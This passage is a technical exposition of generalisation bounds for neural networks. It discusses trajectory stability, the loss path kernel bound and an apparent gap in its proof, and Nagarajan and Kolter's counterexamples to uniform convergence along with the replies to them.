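With J = 1 and a single model, this becomes an ordinary stability bound. With J = n and a fixed class, for which s is zero, it becomes the standard Rademacher bound on average. Otherwise, increasing J reduces the complexity term like 1/√J but increases the other term like sJ. The two balance at J = s^(−2/3), where both are of order s^(1/3). If s is of order 1/n, the bound falls like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a bound that falls like 1/√n. In the example with E = 50 and s = 1/n, the lifetime version of this bound is 0.60.

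For convex gradient flow, s is at most 2L²T/n, because each model is paired with the model at the same time on the other trajectory. At the best stopping time this is of order 1/√n, so the trajectory bound shrinks only like n^(−1/6). This is a poor result for convex gradient flow, since applying Feldman and Vondrák's inequality at many closely spaced times would cover the whole path at a rate of 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. For stochastic training the available limit on s is weaker still. The step at which the worst model occurs can depend on the random batches, so the proof sums the separations at all N steps, which gives s of order N²/n for smooth convex losses.

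The same paper estimates s for two networks, a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100 and a graph network on a version of MNIST, each fine-tuned for 500 steps from a trained starting point. The researchers replaced 50 training examples, retrained, and compared the losses along the two trajectories. The largest measured gap in classification error ranged from 4.6 to 12.8 percentage points, depending on the network and settings. The corresponding bounds were 8 to 15 times as large, at 48 to 105 points, and six of the eight were below 100. These bounds are optimistic because s is defined over every possible example, and the researchers checked only 500 held-out ones.

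## The loss path kernel bound

For non-convex losses, the stability bound on the generalisation gap grows exponentially with training time. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed a way to avoid this growth. They treat the trained model as a kernel model whose kernel depends on the training path, apply the Rademacher bound for kernel models, and use stability to control how much the kernel varies between training sets. The method relies on an exact formula for the final loss, given in *Analyzing Generalization of Neural Networks through Loss Path Kernels* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023).

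### The final loss as a sum over training examples

F is again the training loss, and L the steepest slope of the loss on any single example. Write ℓ(w, z) for the loss of the parameters w on an example z, which may or may not be in the training set. Along the flow, the chain rule gives

dℓ(w, z)/dt = ∇ℓ(w, z)·dw/dt = −(1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(w, z)·∇ℓ(w, zᵢ).

At each moment, a training example lowers the loss on z if the two loss gradients point in similar directions, and raises it if they point in opposite ones. Integrating over the training time T gives the identity

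final loss on z = initial loss on z − (1/n) Σ K(z, zᵢ),

where K(z, z′) = ∫₀ᵀ ∇ℓ(w(t), z)·∇ℓ(w(t), z′) dt is the loss path kernel. The identity is exact for any network and loss with continuous derivatives, whatever the width.

In the rent problem, flats from different districts have perpendicular loss gradients, so their kernel value is zero. The kernel value of the district 1 flat with itself is 0.64(1 − e^(−T)). Training lowers the flat's loss by half that amount, from 0.32 to 0.32e^(−T). A new flat from district 3 has kernel value zero with both training flats, so its loss stays at 0.125 however long training runs.

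*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) restates a similar formula that Domingos derived in 2020 for a model's output. In that formula, a training example's contribution also depends on its current prediction error, which changes along the path. Moving this error into the kernel makes the kernel asymmetric, so the classical kernel bounds don't apply. A formula for the loss has a symmetric kernel because the loss gradient at each example already contains that example's error. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026) describes an extension of Domingos's formula to stochastic gradient descent that uses stochastic differential equations and a smoothness assumption that excludes ReLU networks.

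We can read the identity as a linear model. The features of an example z are its loss gradients at all times from 0 to T, and the inner product of two examples' features is K. The final loss is then the initial loss plus the inner product of these features with a weight vector, namely minus the average of the training examples' features. The squared length of this weight vector is

(1/n²) ΣΣ K(zᵢ, zⱼ) = ∫₀ᵀ ‖∇F‖² dt,

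which is the loss reduction, by the energy identity. For losses between 0 and 1 it never exceeds 1.

### The 2023 bound

For a kernel fixed in advance and weight vectors of length at most B, the classical complexity bound is B√(trace)/n, where the trace is Σ K(zᵢ, zᵢ). It comes from the correlation that the best function achieves with given random signs σᵢ, which is

(B/n) √(ΣΣ σᵢσⱼK(zᵢ, zⱼ)).

The diagonal terms, with i = j, add up to the trace, and the off-diagonal terms average to zero, as in the proof for linear models.

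The loss path kernel is not fixed in advance, because the path depends on the sample. In 2023 Chen and colleagues therefore considered the kernels from every training set that the distribution allows, as long as the loss reduction is at most B². Now the best kernel can depend on the signs, and the off-diagonal terms no longer cancel. For each pair, the worst kernel gives the largest possible value of K(zᵢ, zⱼ) when σᵢσⱼ is 1, and the smallest when it is −1. The average is half the range of K(zᵢ, zⱼ), written Δᵢⱼ, which leads to

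complexity ≤ (B/n) √(largest trace + Σ Δᵢⱼ), with the sum over i ≠ j.

The 2025 paper lists three weaknesses of this bound. First, nobody can compute the largest trace over an infinite family of kernels. Second, estimating that trace requires training on data sets other than the one at hand. Third, the sum of the Δᵢⱼ has about n² terms, so the bound does not shrink unless the ranges shrink with n.

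The 2023 paper also proves an alternative bound, based on how far apart the final losses from different training sets can be. Chen and colleagues tested the smaller of the two bounds by training a network with 100 hidden units to tell the MNIST digits 1 and 7 apart, using 1,000 images. At T = 1,000 the complexity was 0.03. With constants left out, a norm-based bound gave 140.7 and a bound that counts parameters gave 55,957. In a second comparison with 1,000 hidden units, the new bound gave 0.026 and a tangent-kernel bound gave 1.44.

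The value of 0.03 is the maximum over at most 100 randomly drawn training sets, but the theorem requires the maximum over all possible ones, so 0.03 is not a proved limit. A statistical extrapolation from the random draws raised it to 0.06. But the theorem's class can also contain training sets that random draws almost never produce, such as 1,000 pictures of sevens, unless the limit on the loss reduction excludes them. The standard bound also doubles the complexity and adds a confidence term of 0.13 at δ = 0.05, so even with 0.03 the limit on the gap would be 0.19. Computing the estimate with 20 extra training sets took 500 seconds, compared with 0.29 seconds for training the network.

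### The 2025 bound and its main term

The 2025 bound uses only the training set and the path that training took. With probability at least 1 − δ, for losses between 0 and 1 with slope at most L and curvature at most β,

generalisation gap ≤ Γ + ε + 3√(ln(4n/δ)/(2n)),

where R is the loss reduction and

Γ = (2/n) √R √(Σ ∫₀ᵀ ‖∇ℓ(w(t), zᵢ)‖² dt).

The main term Γ is twice the classical kernel bound, as in the standard Rademacher bound. Here √R is the length of the weight vector, and the sum is the trace. The confidence term has an extra ln n because Chen and colleagues apply the standard bound n times, once for each possible limit on that length.

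A small rearrangement makes Γ easier to interpret. Let M be the average over training examples of the integrated squared gradient, divided by the integrated squared gradient of the training loss, which is R. Then

Γ = 2R √(M/n).

If all training examples have the same gradient at every moment, M is 1 and Γ is 2R/√n, its smallest possible value for a given loss reduction. If the gradients are perpendicular, M is n and Γ is 2R for every n. M can exceed n if the gradients mostly cancel. The bound shrinks like 1/√n when the examples have similar gradients, so that learning from one example helps with the others.

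In the rent problem the gradients are perpendicular, so Γ rises to 0.5 as training converges, although the true gap is only 0.042. Suppose every rent in the city with a million districts is 0.6 and the n training flats come from different districts. Training removes the whole initial loss of 0.18, so Γ is 0.36 for every n. The true gap stays close to 0.18 as long as n is much smaller than a million, so Γ should not shrink as n grows within that range.

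Training lowers the first part of the risk bound by R but adds Γ. The rearrangement also shows that the sum of the first part and Γ falls below the initial training loss only if M is less than n/4.

### When Γ falls like 1/√n

Each squared gradient is at most L², so the trace is at most nL²T. With R at most 1, this gives

Γ ≤ 2L√(T/n).

For L = 1 and n = 10,000, the right-hand side is 0.06 at T = 10, 0.2 at T = 100 and 1 at T = 2,500. The 1/√n rate therefore requires either a training time that does not grow with n, or gradients that shrink fast enough for the integral of their squares to stay bounded. If the remaining training loss falls like e^(−αT), training for time (ln n)/(2α) reduces it to about 1/√n and increases the bound by only a factor of √(ln n).

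Γ levels off only if the gradient of each individual example goes to zero. It is not enough for the average gradient to vanish, as noisy labels show. Suppose that labels are 0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance, and a model with a single parameter w predicts w for every example. The loss is half the squared error, w starts at 0.5, and n = 10,000. By T = 10, w has practically reached the average label, and the expected gap is 0.000025. But the gradient of each example stays near 0.5 in size, so Γ keeps growing even though w has practically stopped changing. It is 0.011 at T = 10, 0.11 at T = 1,000 and 3.5 at T = 1,000,000. An overparameterised network that fits every label avoids this growth because all its individual gradients go to zero.

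### The second term

The term ε pays for the difference between the actual kernel and the kernels from other training sets. For convex losses, replacing one example changes each kernel value by at most 2L²βT²/n, because the two paths separate by at most 2Lt/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, the trace then varies between training sets by about T²√n. Taking the square root and dividing by n turns this into T/n^(3/4). A cruder estimate, which just puts L²T for every diagonal entry, gives √(T/n). ε is the smaller of the two. For non-convex losses, e^(T/2) replaces T in the first estimate, and for strongly convex ones √T does. Chen and colleagues tabulate the resulting orders, up to logarithms:

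| Training time T of order | Strongly convex | Convex | Non-convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−3/4) | n^(−3/4) | n^(−3/4) |
| (ln n)/2 | n^(−3/4) | n^(−3/4) | n^(−1/2) |
| √n | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/4) |
| n | n^(−1/4) | constant | constant |

For n = 10,000, these powers are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants. Where ε is of order n^(−3/4), it soon becomes much smaller than the confidence term as n grows, and Γ is the term to examine.

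The entry for non-convex losses at T = (ln n)/2 matters most for neural networks. The exponential estimate contains e^(βT/2), so it gives n^(−1/2) only if β is at most 1. For larger β, the bound comes from the crude estimate, which still gives n^(−1/2) up to a logarithm but does not use stability. For unstable losses, the theorem therefore depends entirely on how its proof treats the off-diagonal terms.

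### The off-diagonal terms

To control these terms, Chen and colleagues use a lemma that replaces the sum of the ranges Δᵢⱼ, which can be of order n², with

4L²T√(6n ln 2n) + 8L²T.

The preprint's appendix proves the bound in three steps. First, a decoupling inequality replaces the products σᵢσⱼ with products of two independent sets of signs, which introduces a factor of 4. Hoeffding's inequality then limits each row sum Σⱼ σ′ⱼK(zᵢ, zⱼ) to about L²T√n, and a union bound extends this to all n rows. Finally, Hoeffding's inequality limits the signed sum of these row sums.

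The last step contains a slip. The appendix correctly derives that the signed sum of n rows, each of size √n, is of order n, but the next line has only √n. A class of two kernels, one equal to L²T for every pair and the other zero, shows that √n is too small. The larger of the two off-diagonal sums is then about 0.48nL²T on average, or 4,840L²T for n = 10,000, while the lemma's bound is only 3,090L²T. With order n instead of √n, the proof gives an ε of order √(T/n) even for short training, so the n^(−3/4) entries in the table become n^(−1/2). ε is then as large as Γ can be, so Γ is no longer clearly the leading term.

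The other problem is more serious, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to a kernel chosen before the signs, while the lemma needs a bound for the kernel that fits the signs best. The union bound covers only the n rows, not the kernels in the class. Extending it to a class of N kernels would multiply the sum by about ln N. This factor matters little if N is a power of n, but it ruins the result if N grows exponentially with n. The 2023 argument with the ranges Δᵢⱼ doesn't have this problem, which is why it can produce a sum of order n².

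### An unstable loss as a test

Gradient flow can in fact produce such a rich class within a training time of order ln n. The following example borrows ideas from Burla and Livni and from Amir and colleagues, and it uses an enormous number of parameters, which the theorem permits. There are n² equally likely examples, so a training set of n contains few repeats and misses nearly all of them. The parameters form two blocks:

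- The record has one parameter for each possible example. Each training example pushes its own parameter up, and a quadratic term common to all losses stops it at a height of order 1/n. The record settles to an accuracy well below 1/n after a time of about (ln n)/(2β).
- The ridge has one parameter for each possible training set, and all of them start at zero. A common term −β/2 times the squared length of this block makes any displacement grow like e^(βt) until the length is about 1. Another common term gives the parameter for training set S a push of order 1/n, but only while the record matches S.

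The push affects only the parameter for the actual training set. That parameter takes about (ln n)/β more time to grow from about 1/n to 1, while the other ridge parameters stay at zero. We then add a penalty of 0.2 to the loss on each example, which switches on smoothly when the ridge parameter of any training set without that example passes 3/4. The penalty therefore ends up applying to every unseen example but to no training example.

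The generalisation gap is therefore close to 0.2 for every large n, at a training time of about 1.5(ln n)/β. Slopes and curvatures stay bounded as n grows, because the term that causes the push is only of order 1/n² high and of order 1/n wide. Γ is of order √(ln n/n) here, by the limit 2L√(T/n), and so are ε and the confidence term. The theorem would therefore force the gap to zero as n grows, but the gap stays near 0.2, so the theorem's non-convex case cannot hold as generally as stated.

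The proof breaks down at the off-diagonal terms. For random signs, one possible training set contains every sample example with a minus sign at least once and no other examples. Along its path, all examples with a plus sign acquire the same penalty gradient, so their kernel values with each other rise together. There are about n²/4 such pairs, all with σᵢσⱼ = 1, and their terms sum to order n².

The theorem's conclusion is safer where ordinary stability already gives a 1/√n rate, which it does for convex losses up to a training time of order √n and for non-convex losses up to about (ln n)/(2β). The proof combines stability with Rademacher complexity to avoid exponential growth beyond that second time, but the example shows that this is impossible without a further assumption. A Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with a fixed constant would exclude the example, because training starts on a ridge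 where the slope is tiny although much of the loss remains. But the proof does not use such a condition to limit the off-diagonal terms.

### Wide networks and kernel regression

We can still calculate Γ for particular models and compare it with other bounds. For squared loss and a network whose tangent kernel has eigenvalues between λmin and λmax throughout training, Chen and colleagues obtain

Γ ≤ √((2λmax/λmin) × (‖y − f₀‖²/n) × (1 − e^(−2λminT/n))),

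where f₀ holds the initial predictions on the training inputs. For short training times this is of order √(λmaxT/n). At convergence the last factor is 1, and the limit need not fall with n. If the labels are plus or minus one and the initial predictions are zero, it is at least 1.41 for every n, so it is vacuous for a loss that never exceeds 1.

The calculation for kernel regression keeps more detail. For gradient flow from zero to convergence on a kernel matrix K with diagonal entries at most k, the result is

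Γ ≤ ‖y‖ √(k yᵀK⁻¹y)/n.

For the tangent kernel H of a very wide ReLU network, k is 1/2. With labels of plus or minus one, the limit is √(yᵀH⁻¹y/(2n)), which is half the first term of the bound by Arora and colleagues. In the earlier example with 1,000 training examples and eigenvalues of 25 and 0.25, this limit is 0.14 for labels in the top ten directions and 1.40 for random signs. The version with λmax and λmin gives 14 in both cases, because it replaces every diagonal entry with the largest eigenvalue and every decay rate with the slowest one.

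### Learning a single direction

In a single-index model, the label depends on the input only through one direction, so y = g(θ*·x) plus noise, where the unit vector θ* and the function g are unknown. The inputs x are Gaussian with d coordinates. A fixed kernel does not adapt to θ*, and it needs about d^p examples if g is a polynomial of degree p. A network can need fewer examples by first finding θ*.

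Chen and colleagues evaluate Γ for a training scheme by Bietti and colleagues (2022). All N hidden units share one direction θ and differ only in their fixed biases and signs. The flow first moves θ alone, then also trains the output weights, with a penalty of λ times their squared length. The difficulty depends on the information exponent s, the lowest degree above zero that appears in the Hermite expansion of g. With a larger s, a random initial direction gives less information about θ*.

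The penalty keeps the squared length of the output weights below order 1/λ, so each squared gradient is at most of order d²/λ². Multiplying by the training time gives, up to logarithms,

Γ ≤ √(d^(s/2+1)/(nλ²) + λ²d).

A small λ shrinks the second term but increases the first. The two are equal at λ⁴ = d^(s/2)/n, which gives (d^(s/2+2)/n)^(1/4). This falls only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

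However, that choice of λ violates a condition of the training scheme, which requires n to be at least of order (d + N)d^(s−1)/λ⁴. Putting in λ⁴ = d^(s/2)/n turns the condition into (d + N)d^(s/2−1) ≤ 1, up to constants and logarithms, which is false for large d. For N up to order d, the smallest permitted λ⁴ is of order d^s/n, and Γ is then at most of order

(d^(s+2)/n)^(1/4).

The rate in n is the same, but the bound needs more examples before it becomes small. With d = 100 and s = 2, the threshold rises from a million examples to 100 million. The network keeps an advantage over a fixed kernel only if the degree p is above s + 2, as with a polynomial of degree 10 that also has a quadratic part. The model also violates the assumptions of the main theorem, since ReLU units are not smooth and squared loss is unbounded.

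### Training on batches

For stochastic gradient flow, Chen and colleagues let the flow follow the loss on one batch of m examples for one unit of time, then switch to the next batch. The identity for the final loss still holds, with a separate kernel for each interval. For a sequence of batches fixed in advance, the bound becomes

gap ≤ (2/n) Σ √Rₜ √(Σᵢ ∫ ‖∇ℓ(w, zᵢ)‖² dt) + a term of order T/√n.

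The outer sum runs over the intervals, and the inner sum runs over all n examples. Each integral covers one interval, and Rₜ is the amount by which the flow lowers the loss on its current batch. The sum of the Rₜ can be far larger than the total loss reduction, because the loss on a batch may rise again while training uses other batches.

The extra term comes from bounding every diagonal kernel entry by L² in each interval, without using stability. It shrinks as 1/√n only if the number of batches T stays fixed as n grows. But a single pass over the data takes n/m batches of size m, which makes the term of order √n/m, and this grows with n when m is fixed.

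In a ResNet-18 run from the paper's experiments, fifty passes over 50,000 images in batches of 128 take about 19,550 steps, so T/√n is 87. Giving each batch a time equal to the step size, 0.001 here, would make this part of the bound much smaller. But the proof also applies a union bound over n possible limits for each batch, which adds a confidence term of 3√((T ln n + ln(2/δ))/(2n)). For the same run, this term is about 4.4 regardless of the step size.

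### Γ in trained networks

The first experiment stays close to the theorem. Chen and colleagues trained a network with 400 hidden units to tell cats from dogs, using 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, the logistic loss and a smooth activation function. They took 8,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent with step size 0.01, so T is 80, and approximated the integral in Γ by a sum over the steps. Γ and the true gap both rose at first and then levelled off. A norm-based bound from 2017 gave 12,557 for the trained network.

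The paper plots Γ and the gap as curves but reports no numerical values for either. The formulas give a rough range for Γ. Its lower limit is 2R/√n, which would be 0.022 if training removed the whole initial loss of about 0.69. Its upper limit is 2L√(T/n), which is 0.28L. The plots of Γ leave out ε and the confidence term, which is 0.12 at δ = 0.05.

Both the gap and Γ increased with the share of labels replaced by random ones. Random labels keep the individual gradients large for longer because the network has to fit each label separately, and this raises M in the rearranged formula. The experiment is good evidence that Γ, unlike bounds that depend only on the architecture, responds to how hard the labels are to fit.

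The larger experiments use the stochastic version. They cover ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, trained for 50 epochs on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and networks with 1,000 hidden units, trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The CIFAR-10 models first improved on test data and then overfitted, while the MNIST network overfitted less. Γ followed the gap in all four cases. Chen and colleagues compare these results with a theory by Montanari and Urbani, in which two-layer networks learn features early and overfit at training times of order n. Chen and colleagues also suggest using Γ to choose a stopping time without test data.

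A related score also helped Chen and colleagues choose between architectures in 2023. They added twice a simplified batch version of the complexity to the training loss, and computed the sum for 100 random architectures after one or two epochs. On CIFAR-10, the architecture with the lowest score after two epochs reached 93.79 per cent test accuracy, averaged over four searches, compared with 94.37 per cent for the best architecture in the whole collection. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 72.76 and 73.51 per cent. Scoring an architecture took about 0.04 hours of computing time, while training it fully took 1.8 hours or more. The training loss in the score may partly explain this success, since architectures that learn quickly often end up more accurate.

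A correlation between Γ and the generalisation gap over training time is weaker evidence than it looks. For full-batch gradient flow, Γ never decreases, because the loss reduction and the integrated squared gradients never decrease. A gap that widens during training will therefore correlate with Γ, but also with any other quantity that grows, such as the path length or T. If the gap narrowed late in training, Γ would not decrease with it.

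These curves also don't show how Γ and the gap depend on n, because each run uses a single sample size. A quantity that tracks the gap perfectly at n = 4,000 could still shrink too slowly, or not at all, as n grows. Testing the 1/√n rate would require training the same network on samples of different sizes, with the same stopping rule, and comparing how fast Γ and the gap fall. It would be useful to record the ratio M as well, because for a fixed loss reduction Γ follows the 1/√n rate only if M stays bounded.

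## What happens to the bounds as the sample grows

A bound falls like 1/√n only if its numerator stays bounded as n grows. The experiments with Γ don't show whether it does, because each used a single sample size. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, varied n and measured the effect on bounds that depend on how far the weights move.

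### Distances and bounds on MNIST

Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks with five layers and width 1,024 on MNIST training sets of different sizes. They used cross-entropy loss and stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 and one example per batch. Training stopped when 99 per cent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, where the margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Networks trained with different n therefore fit their training data similarly well.

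The test error fell like n^(−0.43), which is close to 1/√n. The distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4. Two published bounds for deep networks, one by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) and one by Neyshabur and colleagues (2018), grew like n^0.68. Both bounds include the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector, multiplied across all layers. This product grew in proportion to n, so it still contributed growth of n^0.5 after division by √n.

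The results depended on the batch size and the depth. The table shows the factor by which the test error and the bounds would change with ten times as much data, according to the fitted exponents.

| Network | Batch size | Test error | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, width 1,024 | 1 | 0.37 | 4.8 |
| Five layers, width 1,024 | 32 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | 1 | 0.45 | 0.86 |

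With batches of 32, the bounds fell like n^(−0.23), but halving them would still take 20 times as much data, compared with 5 times for the test error. For the network with one hidden layer, the bounds were almost constant. Changing the width of the deep network did not stop its bounds from growing, like n^0.94 for width 128 and n^0.79 for width 2,000.

Nagarajan and Kolter checked in several ways whether the growth was an artefact. Cross-entropy pushes the weights towards infinity, so they repeated the experiment with squared loss, which has minimisers at a finite distance. The distance still grew like n^0.35, while the test error fell like n^(−0.38). Using the median margin instead of a margin of 10 slowed the growth of the bounds only to n^0.48 and added a training term of 0.5.

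Moving the centre of the ball cannot stop its radius from growing with n. When two networks were trained from the same initial weights on independent training sets, the distance between them grew with n at a rate similar to their distance from the start. Any ball that contains both networks has a radius of at least half the distance between them. However, all the networks on the straight line between the two had the same test error. The region that training reaches therefore gets larger without its models getting worse, at least along these lines.

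### What the growth does to distance-based bounds

Suppose the radius r grows like n^0.4 in the networks to which the earlier bounds apply. A complexity term proportional to r/√n then falls like n^(−0.1), and halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data. The two-layer bound of Liu and colleagues contains r²/√n, which grows like n^0.3, so ten times as much data doubles that term. Putting the distance into Lei and Xie's path-norm result gives a bound that contains (‖v(0)‖ + r)r. This bound behaves like the r/√n term while r is small compared with the initial output weights, and like the r²/√n term after that.

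With the exponent of 0.35 for squared loss, a bound linear in the radius r shrinks as n^(−0.15), while a quadratic one grows as n^0.2. For the bounds to shrink as fast as a test error of n^(−0.43), r would have to grow no faster than n^0.07 in the linear case and n^0.035 in the quadratic case.

These figures do not transfer directly to gradient flow, because batches of one example are about as far from it as training gets. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that noise in the updates causes part of the growth. A rough estimate supports this. If the noise in a single example's gradient has size σ, a step with batch size b moves the weights by about ησ/√b in a random direction. Over N steps these movements add up to ησ√(N/b), as in a random walk. A fixed number E of passes over the data takes N = En/b steps, which gives

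distance due to noise ≈ ησ√(En)/b.

This grows like √n for every fixed batch size, but it is 1/32 as large with batches of 32 as with batches of one. Full-batch training has no such term. The estimate leaves out the effect of the loss, which can limit the random walk. In the experiments, increasing the batch size at n = 16,384 lowered the bounds by a factor of about 100, while the test error rose slightly.

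### The measurement by Liu and colleagues

In their experiment on two CIFAR-10 classes, Liu and colleagues found that the expression

1/(c²(1−θ)²√n) + √(m/n)

fell as n grew from 1,000 to 10,000, with a network width m of 512. They measured c and θ in five runs at each of ten sample sizes. They also flipped some of the labels in the full set of 10,000 images. As the share of flipped labels rose, c fell and θ rose, and both changes increase the limit on the distance. The bound therefore responds to label noise in the right direction.

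The second term falls from 0.72 to 0.23 over this range regardless of training, so only the first term is informative. With constants like those fitted to the MNIST perceptron, the first term would be about 157 at n = 1,000 and would dominate the sum. It falls only if 1/(c(1−θ)) grows more slowly than n^0.25. If this factor grew like n^0.4, the first term would double between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. The result is therefore better than the growth on MNIST would suggest, although Liu and colleagues fit no exponent and don't show that c and θ stay constant.

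The design of the experiment probably explains much of the difference. Liu and colleagues used a step size of 0.01 in their full-batch runs and stopped at a training loss of 0.001 or after 20,000 steps, so the training time T was at most 200. The initial loss for two classes is about 0.69, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound limits the distance for gradient flow to √(200 × 0.69), or about 12, for every n. In the MNIST experiment, one pass over the data takes n steps of size 0.1, so the training time is 100 for n = 1,000 and 6,000 for n = 60,000.

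The networks also differ in depth, and Nagarajan and Kolter found that their bounds behaved better for shallow networks. They measured the distance directly, whereas Liu and colleagues computed a limit on it from fitted constants. Recording the distance in full-batch runs that all end at the same training loss, with no cap on the number of steps, would distinguish between these explanations.

### A linear classifier for which uniform convergence fails

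In the city with a million districts, the growing distance correctly indicated that the model would predict poorly in new districts, because the training data contained little information about them. Nagarajan and Kolter construct a problem in which the distance grows in the same way but the model predicts almost perfectly.

Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where the label y is plus or minus one and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part has D independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. The learner starts from w = 0 and adds yx to w for each training example. Each addition is a gradient step of size 1 on the loss −y(w·x), and gradient flow on the average of this loss reaches the same w at T = n.

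The signal part of w is then 2nu, which points in the right direction. The noise part of w is the sum of the training examples' noise parts, each multiplied by that example's label. The learner classifies an example correctly if the score y(w·x) is positive. For n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the scores are as follows.

| Example | From the signal | From its own noise part | From other examples' noise | Typical score |
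|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 0 ± 1 | 36 |
| Fresh example | 4 | none | 0 ± 1 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise part reversed | 4 | −32 | 0 ± 1 | −28 |

The model classifies all the training examples correctly. It misclassifies a fresh example only if the noise contributes less than −4, which happens about four times in 100,000. But if we reverse the noise part of every training example, the model misclassifies all of them.

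Uniform convergence fails because of this reversed sample. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so a reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform convergence guarantee with δ = 0.05 may exclude a set of samples with a total probability of up to 5 per cent, but it must hold for all the others. A random sample has at most a 5 per cent chance of being in the excluded set, and so does its reversal. The guarantee must therefore cover both the sample and its reversal at least 90 per cent of the time.

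The model trained on such a sample has a population risk of 0.00004, but its average loss on the reversed sample is 1. A two-sided guarantee bounds the difference between these two numbers for every model in the class and every covered sample, so the bound must be at least 0.99996. The argument uses only models that the learner outputs, all with almost no population risk, so shrinking the class further doesn't help. Nagarajan and Kolter prove the result for any δ up to 1/4, with D at least of order n ln n, and for margin-based losses as well as the error rate.

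One limitation is that the distribution changes with n, since the length of u is 1/√n. If we instead fix the length at 1/√1,000 and let n grow, the signal contributes 4n/1,000 to each score. Above 8,000 examples this exceeds 32, so the model also classifies the reversed sample correctly and the proof no longer works. The norm-based bound for linear models also shrinks as n grows. With the smallest training margin as the scale of the loss, its complexity term is about 1.9 at n = 1,000, 0.6 at n = 100,000 and 0.19 at n = 1,000,000. For a fixed distribution, this term eventually falls like 1/√n in this example, but long after the true error has become negligible.

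Nagarajan and Kolter also found the effect in a ReLU network trained on a fixed distribution. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the network had one hidden layer of 100,000 units. As n rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly like 1/√n. They then moved every training input to the other sphere and switched its label, which gives a sample with the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified every point in this new sample, even with about 60,000 training points. Its decision boundary bends around each training point, but these bends take up so little space that a fresh input rarely falls in one.

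### Which of the earlier bounds this affects

The standard Rademacher bound limits the gap between population risk and training loss in both directions, although it is stated only for population risk minus training loss. Reversing all the random signs leaves their distribution unchanged, so replacing every loss g by 1 − g does not change the complexity. The same number therefore also limits training loss minus population risk. As a result, the bound must be close to 1 or larger for most samples in the linear example.

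This applies to the ball of Liu and colleagues, to the bound by Arora and colleagues for very wide networks, and to any other result that applies the standard bound to a fixed set containing nearly all the trained models. For a ball, we can check this directly in the example, where w has length 6√n and the inputs have length about 5.7. With a margin of 36, twice the complexity is 2 × 6 × 5.7/36 ≈ 1.9 for every n. The bounds remain valid, and they still fall like 1/√n when a parameter vector of fixed length fits the data, but they cannot explain good predictions in problems like this one.

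The loss path kernel bound also starts from a fixed class of all the models the flow could produce. The loss −y(w·x) is unbounded, so the theorem does not cover it, but we can still compute Γ. The squared gradient of the loss on a single example averages about 32, and the squared gradient of the training loss is about 36/n. Their ratio M is therefore 0.89n, and Γ is 1.9 times the loss reduction for every n.

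Stability arguments do not require a fixed class, so the theorem does not apply to them. But a stability bound based on the distance between parameters is no better here. Replacing a training example lowers the score on it from about 36 to about 4. If the loss rises from 0 to 1 as the score falls from 4 to 0, its slope is 1/4, and the distance-based limit on the change in loss is at least 32/4 = 8. The loss typically changes little, because both scores usually classify the example correctly. Stability arguments can therefore still work if they track the change in loss directly instead of bounding it through the parameters. The effective-rank analysis of benign overfitting also avoids this problem, because it computes the excess risk directly.

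The result says nothing direct about the conversion by Foster and colleagues, which requires uniform convergence of gradients rather than losses.

### Replies to the failure of uniform convergence

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2020), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that the class need not contain the trained model. They compare the trained model with a surrogate that is easier to analyse, and write

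population risk of the model = population risk of the surrogate + difference between the two risks.

Uniform convergence then has to hold only for the surrogates. In the linear example, we can replace the noise part of w with its average, which is zero. This gives the surrogate 2nu, which is the same for every sample and gives each example a score of 4, so it never makes an error. The risks of w and the surrogate differ by the chance that the noise outweighs the signal on a fresh example, which is 0.00004.

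Nagarajan and Kolter had considered the same simplified classifier. They objected that a bound for it does not explain why the original generalises, and that no uniform convergence argument can extend the bound to the original. Negrea and colleagues extend it with a separate probability calculation, for one problem modelled on this example and another modelled on benign overfitting in linear regression. For a deep network, the difficulty is finding such a simplified classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks also combine a simple part, which determines most predictions, with fluctuations specific to the sample, but the two are harder to separate in the trained weights than in the linear example.

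Explicit regularisation might also avoid this problem. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their results do not rule out uniform convergence for training with weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step. In their example, though, the usual penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² does not help. The minimiser of the penalised loss is the average of the vectors yx divided by λ, which points in the same direction as the weights learned without the penalty. The penalty makes the scores smaller but does not change their signs, so the classifier still misclassifies the reversed sample. A useful regulariser would have to suppress the noise part of the weights more than the signal part. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that the methods behind some of the better bounds, such as compressing a network or adding noise to its weights, may do this.

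The proof also depends on the guarantee being two-sided. It uses a model with high loss on a possible training set and low population risk, whereas an overfitted model has low training loss and high population risk. All the models in the pruned class have a population risk of about 0.00004, so population risk minus training loss can never exceed that. Using this fact to explain generalisation would be circular, because it assumes that the models predict well. A useful one-sided argument has to exclude the harmless cases, where training loss is higher than population risk, without knowing the population risk.

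*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* does this by considering only models that fit the actual training set exactly. When the reversed sample is the training set, the model trained on the original sample misclassifies all of it and is excluded. Because of this restriction, a ball whose radius grows like √n could still give a nearly exact bound for linear regression. Nagarajan and Kolter note that it is difficult to make the standard tools purely one-sided. They show that even PAC-Bayesian bounds, which limit the average risk of a randomly chosen model and are usually stated in one-sided form, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

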